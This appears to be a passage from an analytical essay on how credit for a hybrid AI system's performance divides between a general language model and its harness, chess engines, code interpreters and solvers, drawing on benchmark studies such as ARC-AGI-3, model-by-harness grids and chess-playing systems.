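solver's share = ½ [v(solver) + v(both) − v(model)]

In an invented test of 30 problems, the solver alone solves 10, the model alone solves 4, and together they solve 22. The model adds 4 if it comes first and 12 if it joins the solver, so its share is the average, (4 + 12)/2 = 8. The solver adds 10 if it comes first and 18 if it joins the model, so its share is (10 + 18)/2 = 14. Synergy, the gain over the solver alone, is 22 − 10 = 12. If the solver alone already solved all 30, the model could not add any.

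| Invented case | Solver alone | Model alone | Both | Synergy | Model's share | Solver's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts complement each other | 10 | 4 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Solver is sufficient | 30 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

Shapley shares add up to the 22 problems solved, but ablation losses do not when the parts complement each other. Removing the model loses 12 problems and removing the solver loses 18, a total of 30, because problems that need both parts are counted twice. The solver alone solves 10 problems and the model alone solves 4, so the pair solves 8 more than their combined 14. The Shapley value gives each part half of those 8, but this equal split is a convention, and nothing about the system itself makes it correct.

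When the solver alone is sufficient, the model still receives 2 points of credit, because in one of the two orders it is added first and solves 4 problems. But someone who already has the solver would gain nothing by adding the model, so synergy is the better guide for deciding whether to build the hybrid.

Synergy can also overstate how much a hybrid gains from cooperation between its parts. Suppose the solver's 10 problems and the model's 4 are all different, and a proof assistant can check any answer. Running the two separately and keeping whatever passes the check would solve 14 problems, so only 8 of the 12 points of synergy would come from the parts working together.

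Adding a third part, such as the harness, raises the number of combinations to test from four to eight, and each further part doubles it. A system with ten parts would need 1,024 experiments. This helps explain why researchers usually publish a few ablations rather than a full division of credit.

### Where the division fails

The formula needs a score for each part on its own, and often there isn't one. A chess engine cannot read a question in English, and a proof assistant checks proofs but doesn't propose them. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry prover, is an exception because its symbolic engine can run without the language model. If parts that cannot run alone are scored as zero, two such parts always receive half the credit each. A harness solves nothing without a model, and a model cannot call a tool without a harness, so the formula would split their credit equally whatever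 either did.

When a part is removed, the result also depends on who or what does its job instead. In the invented case, the 30 problems had to be translated into the solver's format before it could attempt them alone. Suppose that mathematicians did this by hand, and that with a crude translation program the solver would have solved only 2 problems instead of 10. With the program, the model's share becomes (4 + 20)/2 = 12 and the solver's becomes (2 + 18)/2 = 10. The model now gets more credit than the solver, although neither has changed, because the mathematicians' work no longer counts towards the solver's score.

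Training also makes credit harder to divide. A model that always had a calculator during training may never have learned to do long arithmetic reliably. Taking the calculator away would show how much this model relies on it, which could be far more than the calculator would add to a model trained without one. The fair comparison would be with a second model trained from the start without the tool, but training a second large general model is rarely affordable.

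### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an example of this reliance, with ordinary software in place of a specialist tool. It is a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. Scores reflect how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the software around the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

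The harnesses differ in what they keep between requests. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. The adapter gives the model no solver and no knowledge of the games.

The two headline figures came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,100, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, at about $17,300. Across the reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve.

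The difference between harnesses also distorted comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examined a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 points of the advertised gap came from changing the harness and the reasoning setting.

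OpenAI had raised the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later tests of Astra point the same way. The published figures are for both changes together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

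OpenAI also said that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness takes away something the model had throughout its training. If a chess player forgot her reasoning after every move and could consult only her own brief notes, her results would be a fair measure of her note-taking but a poor measure of how well she normally plays.

ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness puts every company's model behind the same minimal interface, so the models can be compared directly. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through such an interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its own developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled, which seems right because neither is the model's "true" score.

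The gap gives little support to the services picture, because the Provider Adapter adds no expertise and just gives the model back its own earlier thinking. The general-agent picture needs systems that can sustain a line of thought for long periods, and here ordinary software made that possible.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a path-finder, then added programs that handled combat and predicted how patrols would move. ARC Prize wrote that these results reflect the model and its tools together. The credit would be especially hard to divide here because the model wrote the tools itself.

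### Crossing models with harnesses

When a part cannot run alone, researchers can still measure how much the score changes when they exchange it for another. The usual design is a grid in which every model runs in every harness. Wang and colleagues did this with five models and five harnesses, repeating each of their 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 runs. They then split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation

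The model effect is how far a model's average across all harnesses lies from the overall average, and the harness effect is the same measure for a harness across all models. The interaction is what remains for a particular pair after these two effects, for instance when a harness suits one model unusually well. Rerun variation is the difference between repeated runs of the same pair. Squaring these amounts and adding them up by source gives each source's share of the total variation.

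On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%. The harness mattered most on questions about long patient histories, where the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. Much of the harness's influence was on whether a run produced an answer at all. In the two groups of tasks where Wang and colleagues tracked this, the share of questions answered differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points.

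Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argued nearly the opposite: on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They reasoned that recovering from errors over a long run depends on the harness, because a model receives only the context its harness builds. They tested three models on 100 programming tasks with a bare harness, an improved one, and a full one that checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Measured as variance, the harness effect was 7.8 times as large.

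The results of such grids are easier to compare after setting aside rerun variation and differences in task difficulty, and rescaling the remaining variation to 100%. The shares below for Zhang and colleagues come from splitting their nine published averages in the same way.

| Study | Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 harnesses, medical tasks | 71% | 15% | 15% |
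| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, programming | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses, programming | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate, so the harness was bound to account for most of the variation. Wang and colleagues compared finished harnesses that people already use. A share of variation therefore measures how much the chosen alternatives differ. If every harness in the comparison lets the model run code, that ability adds nothing to the harness's share, even if no model could do the tasks without it.

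Zhang and colleagues said their claim would be refuted by a grid of comparable models on long tasks in which the model mattered more than the harness. The results of Dan and colleagues come close to this for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the two models that scored alike. Changing either the harness or the model moved the score by less than two points, so neither dominated, though scores above 95% leave little room for differences. Zhang and colleagues also counted six cases in which changing the harness changed which of two models scored higher. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which in their design is a single task in one of two runs.

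Small samples are a general weakness of these studies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's score falls from 0.667 in its best harness to 0.400 in its worst. Each combination had only 15 tasks, so the drop amounts to four tasks. When one combination, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, was rerun unchanged, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

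The interaction between model and harness also appears in larger samples. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better at web browsing with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. In Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study using general research questions, one harness raised the reference model's result by 1.29 on the statistical model's scale but lowered Claude Haiku's by about 0.84. The reference model's gain almost vanished in a second selection of the data, so the size of a harness effect also depends on which runs are included.

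Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked what this means for rankings. They reanalysed a later version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with about 30,000 runs. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For a ranking of models, it is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

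M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, T is the variation due to models doing better on some tasks than others, H is the variation due to models suiting some harnesses better than others, and E is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(t × h), but only adding harnesses shrinks H/h.

Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, had reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. Rankings of the models themselves had reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. On the web-browsing benchmark, which had the lowest figure, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability only to 0.153. Buyers can use such a leaderboard to choose a system, but it is poor evidence about which general model deserves the credit. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks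 had only two or three harnesses.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the leaderboard to test specialisation. They compared a generalist harness, which gave the model the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark, with harnesses from earlier work that were each designed for one benchmark. With the same model, the purpose-built harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of research papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs, though the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. This fits Drexler's view that adapting a general model to a focused role is worthwhile, although a better generalist harness might have closed the gap. A year later, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with a bare command line as with structured editing tools. If this also holds for stronger models on harder tasks, where scores are not already close to 100%, specialised software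 around a model will become less valuable as models improve.

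## What does a language model add to a chess engine?

Chess engines play far better than any general model, so in a hybrid of the two, the strength of the moves almost certainly comes from the engine. It is harder to say what the model contributes.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is:

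expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 600 points higher about 97%. No human has reached a rating of 2900. Stockfish, the best-known engine, had passed 3700 by August 2025, according to a headline on Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Engine ratings come from games between engines, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

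### Language models playing alone

That same month, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where general models play games against each other. The eight models in the first chess event received the position as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won with an estimated human rating of 1686, about the level of a decent club player, and Grok 4 came second with 1395, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026).

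The newest figures come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small benchmark in which models play each other and engines with established Lichess ratings. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 2243, or roughly 2130 on the international federation's scale, and GPT-6 Astra had 1996. Carbon had played only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be between 2038 and 2449. If the ratings of 2243 for Carbon and 3700 for Stockfish are accurate, Carbon should score about one point in every 4,400 games against Stockfish.

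The gap is shrinking, though. On the same list, o3, released in April 2025, is rated 1334, so the best rating has risen by about 900 points in nineteen months. Another two and a half years at that pace would close the gap, but the samples are small, engines are improving too, and later points may be harder to gain. Chess ratings also don't closely track general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model, is rated 1643 on this list, while the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1587 at its high reasoning setting.

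Language models used to ruin many games with illegal moves. chessbenchllm allows a model one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal attempt loses the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempt was legal 47.8% of the time, GPT-4's 86.9% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.5%. If errors were independent, Astra would try at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games, and GPT-4 in more than 99%.

Many early failures by language models had little to do with chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 35 models scored zero against an opponent that moved at random, and all their losses came from invalid actions or too many conversation turns. The best model's rating peaked at 758. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 gave unreadably formatted answers 51.1% of the time and illegal moves only 1.6% of the time. A small Qwen model trained on chess chose illegal moves 30.7% of the time, but only 0.2% when its prompt listed the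 legal ones. Any chess program can produce that list instantly, so even a very simple specialist tool can prevent most of this model's illegal moves.

Engines also set the standard in tests that don't involve a full game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether a model can find the best move, as judged by Stockfish, in each of 100 new positions. No frontier model reached 40% when the test came out in December 2025. Five people each tried about 20 of the puzzles, and the best two scored 75%.

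### Asking the engine

Suppose a club player pastes in a game and asks why her knight sacrifice failed. A general model with an engine attached can write the position in FEN, a one-line text code for where every piece stands, and send it to the engine. The engine returns its top-ranked moves, the predicted continuation, and an evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The engine cannot explain this evaluation in words, but the model can, for example by pointing out that the black rook was covering the back rank.

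If a language model paired with a chess engine had to win a game, its best policy would be to play the engine's first choice every time, because overruling the engine would usually make the move worse. Researchers therefore have little reason to measure how strongly a chatbot with Stockfish plays. The studies of such pairings covered here do not report playing strength and mostly measure commentary.

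Work on chess commentary began before modern chatbots. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) describes a commentary model trained jointly with an engine. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) presents a system that uses engine signals to steer the text, intended to free the language model from having to reason about the game at all. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), the system picks out relevant chess concepts from an expert model and puts them in the language model's prompt. The paper reports that the resulting commentary matched or surpassed commentary written by humans.

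*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of the interface between a language model and a chess engine. The study gave language models access to Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source neural-network engine, and set six tasks for which the engine's best move is not the answer. These included predicting the move a human of a given strength would play, judging how interesting a puzzle is, and commenting on whole games.

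Harini and colleagues trained two versions of the same language model. Both received the engine's top moves as text, with probabilities and values. One version also received 32 vectors computed from the engine network's internal state. The text-only version earned lower rewards on every task throughout training, and the gap persisted when the model grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. By the end, the text-only version followed the engine whatever the task was. The larger model with vectors matched or beat GPT-5.1 using Lc0 as an ordinary tool on all six tasks, although GPT-5.1 had no training on them.

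This result weakens one argument for the services picture. Hybrids seemed to answer Ngo's objection about decomposability because people can read what passes between the parts. Here the two parts were still separate, but they worked better together when the engine passed the model some information that people could not read.

### Building the engine into the model

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system that permanently connects a 240-million-parameter network from the chess engine Lc0 to SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with almost no chess training. Extra layers let the language model use the engine network's internal state as it writes each word.

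They trained Queen in stages:

1. They froze both networks and trained only the connection between them (plus new tokens for squares and pieces), using questions with checkable answers. The questions progressed from which pieces stand on a file to what would attack a square several moves later.
2. They trained the system on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol had written, starting from 15,000 positions and discarding those with illegal moves or mistakes. At this point it had a rating of 1782.
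3. They ran seven rounds of self-improvement. Queen explained a position, named three promising moves, and explained the positions that followed. Stockfish checked the moves for mistakes, another language model merged the explanations into one, and Queen trained on the result.

The rating rose to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. In the same tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, both without an engine. These ratings are approximate. Each model played 32 games, and Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) notes that all of Queen's opponents were engines and that the scale relied on the known strength of Leela networks. Sol's rating is almost 500 points higher in these tests than on the Lichess-based list, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's is similar in both.

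The engine network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown. Measured by playing strength, Queen's synergy is therefore 2697 − 2987 = −290. The network played without search, so the gap to a full engine would be larger.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of Queen without the engine network. Its language model received a written list of pieces and squares instead and went through the same first two training stages. After the second stage, this version had a rating of 514, against 1782 for Queen at the same point. Its first move avoided a mistake on 9.7% of puzzles, against 73.9% for Queen. The researchers assign 514 to any system that loses all 32 games, so the real gap could exceed 1,268 points. Novaknown's larger figure of 2,183 compares this version with the finished Queen. Queen did equally badly when it kept the engine network but skipped the question-answering stage,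 so the network did not help until the model had been trained to use it.

Another test by Bhaskar and colleagues shows how little the frontier model mattered for strength. They replaced Sol's explanations with text they generated from templates, using the hand-written evaluation rules of an older Stockfish. After three rounds of self-improvement, this version reached 2497, against 2346 for the version that learned from Sol.

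The language model's contribution shows in the explanations, where the evidence is weaker. Queen's first move avoided a mistake on 91.6% of tactical puzzles, compared with 81.9% for Sol. Over the whole predicted line, the lead shrank to 68.8% against 65.1%, probably because the engine network receives only the starting position and the language model must track the later ones itself. Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for correct use of chess concepts, giving Queen 2.76 and itself 3.61. No human players judged the explanations, although teaching players is one of the system's main purposes.

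### Training a model to search for itself

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (December 2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a language model on board-game data until it could track positions and estimate the value of each move. In one version, an ordinary search program used the model to explore continuations without consulting any game engine. In the other, the model wrote out a search tree as text and chose a move from it. They reported grandmaster-level chess from searches that examined far fewer positions than conventional engines do.

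This removed the engine from play, but the model was still specialised because it had learned from game data with engine evaluations as the teaching signal. Each of Queen's seven rounds of self-improvement similarly trains the model to give in one step the answer it had previously reached by looking ahead. General models with long private reasoning have reached ratings of about 2000 to 2200 without an engine. A general model could therefore eventually learn to do the engine's job, although the effort is hard to justify for chess alone because engines are free.

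### People as the engine's partner

People could once add strength to a chess engine. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

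From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won the first one, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were rated about 1700 and 1400, close to the estimates for o3 and Grok 4. They contributed skill at running the engines, such as deciding which positions deserved more analysis and what to do when two engines disagreed. A general model that plays weak chess could therefore still be useful, provided the engines still make mistakes that a coordinator can catch.

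It is unclear when human partners stopped improving chess engines' results. Cassidy (2014), in *Centaur Chess Shows Power of Teaming Human and Machine*, reported that human-engine teams still won more games than unassisted engines in a tournament that year. Engines have since become much stronger, and a person who overrules one today is far more likely to be wrong. But organisers never ran regular matches between the same engine with and without a human partner, so no series of results shows the advantage shrinking to zero.

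### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A player can't win by calculation alone if all the others combine against them, so a language model should have more to contribute than in chess. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) presented Cicero, which joined a planning engine to a dialogue model.

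Cicero's planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do. It then chose moves that did well against those predictions while staying close to how people play. It passed the intended moves to the dialogue model, which wrote messages to the other players that fit those moves. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or harmful to the plan.

In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This result does not show whether planning or persuasion was responsible. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games with more than 200 hours of human play and analysed the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deception and persuasion, and they concluded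 that it relied on strategy.

The talk probably still mattered, because opponents may gang up on a player who refuses to negotiate, and the planner used the conversation to make its predictions. A fluent but unpersuasive dialogue model could have been enough for the planner to play well. The dialogue model was also barely general by today's standards, since Meta had trained it further on messages from tens of thousands of Diplomacy games.

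Later AI players of Diplomacy have managed without a separate planning engine. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on Diplomacy that beat Cicero's strategic play in the version without negotiation, using 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unmodified 24-billion-parameter model can complete full matches with negotiation when the game is described to it in a suitable text format. Neither result came from anonymous games against people, so neither shows that a general model alone can match Cicero's 2022 performance.

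### Scoring chess and Diplomacy on the five tests

| Test | Chess | Diplomacy | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The general model decides when to ask; the engine picks the move | Cicero's planner picks the moves | Services |
| Breadth | Engines play chess; the same general models play many games | Cicero played only Diplomacy; unmodified models can now complete matches | General agents |
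| Persistence | The engine leads by well over 1,000 points, but the gap is shrinking | Further-trained language models claim to beat Cicero's planner without negotiation | Services in chess, general agents in Diplomacy |
| Removal and swaps | Queen collapses without its engine network and loses no strength when templates replace Sol's explanations | Strategy explained most of Cicero's success | Services |
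| Bounds | The game ends by rule | The game ends by rule | Neither |

The removal results are the strongest evidence here for the services picture, because the specialist supplied most of the strength in both games. They are weaker evidence about the controller, because a model that only passes on an engine's move makes no important decisions. The same model might control a great deal in a task where no engine can find the best move.

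The breadth result instead favors the general model, and it will probably matter more outside games. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's tables for both chess and Werewolf, a hidden-role game played entirely through conversation. Stockfish cannot play Werewolf. A developer who wanted one system for both games would start from the general model and attach the engine for chess.

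## How much do code interpreters and solvers add to a general model?

A chess engine adds chess skill to a hybrid, but a code interpreter helps only as far as the general model can write the right program. Solvers fall between the two because they have a powerful search method built in, but the model must first state the problem in the solver's language.

### Reasoning, code and output

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) trained a small general model, Qwen3-8B, to use a Python interpreter on competition mathematics, and published transcripts of its work. One problem is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which some polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b has all its corners on a circle of radius a + b.

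The model worked in three stages:

1. It reasoned in words. Setting a + b to 1 and writing x for a, it added up the angles that the sides take up at the centre of the circle and got m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π. It saw no way to solve this for x by algebra, so it decided to test every pair numerically.
2. It wrote a program of fewer than 30 lines. For each of the 10,000 pairs, the program checked whether the difference between the two sides of the equation changed sign as x went from 0 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 1. A change of sign means that there is a solution in between.
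3. The interpreter ran the program and returned 940, which the model gave as its answer.

The answer is right, and a strong student could find it without a computer. The polygon exists exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The model reached the answer without identifying this pattern.

The model can also repeat the cycle. On a problem about the roots of two polynomials, it guessed the answer √3 from a simple case. It then computed the roots for several other cases to look for a counterexample, and turned to algebra to justify the guess.

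If a program crashes, the interpreter returns an error message and the model can repair the code. The more serious failure is a program that runs without errors but answers the wrong question. The polygon program would miss a solution if the difference changed sign twice within one interval, because it would then have the same sign at both ends. That doesn't happen in this problem, but if it did, the interpreter would return a wrong number without warning.

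Early systems used the interpreter in a fixed sequence. In the Program-Aided Language model (PAL), a language model turned the question into Python, the interpreter ran it, and the language model put the result into words. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) recounts that researchers then mixed reasoning with tool calls, and later trained models to choose when and how to call a tool. xAI trained Grok 4 through reinforcement learning to use a code interpreter and a web browser.

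A model that uses a tool more doesn't necessarily benefit more from it. When Lin and Xu adjusted the training to favour early use of code, the model's first program came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of programs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Its accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, did not change.

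### Handing the problem to a solver

A code interpreter carries out a method the model has chosen, while a solver supplies the method itself once the model has described the problem.

A planner is a solver that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a problem in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The task file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris that must deliver a package to London. The "drive" action requires a road between the two cities and changes the truck's location. A working plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload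 it.

A sound planner returns only plans that succeed in the world the files describe, and a separate validator can confirm this by stepping through the actions. The guarantee does not extend to the real world. Suppose the truck holds one package at a time and there are two to deliver, but the model leaves the limit out of the files. The planner will return a plan that loads both packages and drives once. That plan correctly solves the translated problem, and the mistake is entirely in the translation.

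A model's translation of a question into formal language can look convincing and still be wrong. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a 2023 test in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Doug Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a question into the formal language of Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense rules. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output at first amazed the Cyc team, but it encoded the date as the thing touching the object. Software can catch only some of these mistakes. According to *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), a compiler's results cannot show whether a formal statement correctly translates the original.

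| | Code interpreter | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplies | A method, written as a program | A description of the problem |
| The tool supplies | Exact execution | The method and the search |
| Errors the tool reports | Crashes | Badly formed descriptions |
| Errors the tool misses | A program that answers a different question | A description that omits or distorts a fact |

Giving the model less to translate can reduce translation errors. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) does this for household tasks in simulated homes. A model that can read images looks for the few facts relevant to the task and writes them into the task file, and symbolic search does the planning. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. A small model in this role was more reliable than a much larger one that handled perception, planning and control together.

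### Why access to code can extend a model's abilities

Lin and Xu also tried to explain in theory why the interpreter helps. They started from the transcripts, meaning complete written solutions, that a model has a realistic chance of producing. If p(y | x) is the probability that a model produces the transcript y for the problem x, the model's empirical support is the set of transcripts whose probability reaches some threshold ε:

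supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Wu and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning on checkable answers cannot make a model produce any transcript that had zero probability before training. Lin and Xu then set out to prove that giving the model a tool removes this limit.

Their proof compares two copies of the same model on a problem that depends on a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the string whenever the same input comes back. One copy can consult the oracle. The other can only guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2^(−m). If p is the first copy's probability of producing a correct transcript and q is the second copy's, then:

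q(y | x) = p(y | x) × 2^(−m)

With a 20-bit string and p at 50%, q is about one in two million. For any threshold between q and p, only the first copy can reach the solution. The first copy can also ignore the oracle, so in theory access to it doesn't hurt performance.

This result rests on strong assumptions, including that the oracle's output has no pattern a model could work out. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot guess information it has no access to, such as an unlisted telephone number. Lin and Xu extended the same argument to web search, where it fits better. The argument gives little reason to expect tools to help with arithmetic, which a model could work through step by step.

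Their second theorem is about which calculation strategies fit within a budget of B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's output and everything that passes to and from the tool. A loop in Python takes the same few tokens whether it runs ten times or ten million times. Writing the steps out in words takes more tokens as the problem grows, so for any budget there is a problem size at which the steps no longer fit but the program still does.

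One problem from the 2025 AIME asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can group the 729 cubes by their remainders and run through the 531,441 possible pairs for the first two numbers. A model that instead wrote out those pairs at one token each would need about 32 times the 16,384 tokens that Lin and Xu allowed per answer.

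This theorem assumes that the program's length is constant, which fails if the model must write out a large table of data. It counts tokens but not the interpreter's running time, so a program that would take a century still counts as feasible. It also requires the model to have some chance of writing the program correctly. Most importantly, it applies to particular strategies, so a model that cannot check half a million pairs may still solve the problem with a better idea, as a contestant with pencil and paper must.

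### Measuring the gain from code alone

Lin and Xu's own tests separate the interpreter's effect from that of web search. They compared their tool-using model with Qwen3-8B working only in text, on two years of AIME problems and 512 of the hardest problems in the Omni-MATH set, and measured how often at least one of k attempts was correct.

| Test | Text, one attempt | Python, one attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
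|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hardest | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Allowing 256 attempts narrows the gap between the text model and the tool-using model but doesn't close it. Within 256 attempts, 15.4% of the 512 Omni-MATH problems were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the text model. A model that ignored its tool whenever the tool was unhelpful would have solved that 1.8% too.

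The tool-using version had also gone through extra reinforcement learning, though, while the text baseline in this comparison is labelled as plain Qwen3-8B. Some of the 15 or so points at one attempt may come from that training. More surprisingly, the tool-using model led by about 9 points even on abstract problems poorly suited to computation. Code might help there by letting the model test guesses, as in the polynomial problem, but the extra training could also explain part of that lead.

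Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an assessment that xAI paid for but did not control, advised readers to disregard AIME results obtained with Python because the contest's problems are written for people working by hand. Its example was the problem about cubes, which no model had solved without tools at the time but which a script solves easily. The advice is sound for judging how good a model is at mathematics, but large differences like this one are what we should look for when measuring how much an interpreter adds.

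### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred fields, so it is a broader test than contest mathematics. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them in xAI's own tests. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives scores with and without tools for two rivals from the same month.

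The best pairs of scores available for 2026 come secondhand from the developers' own documents. Unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card, headed *Humanity’s Last Exam*, give the scores for Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* copies DeepSeek's figures from the company's model card.

| Model | Year | Alone | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of questions missed alone |
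|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
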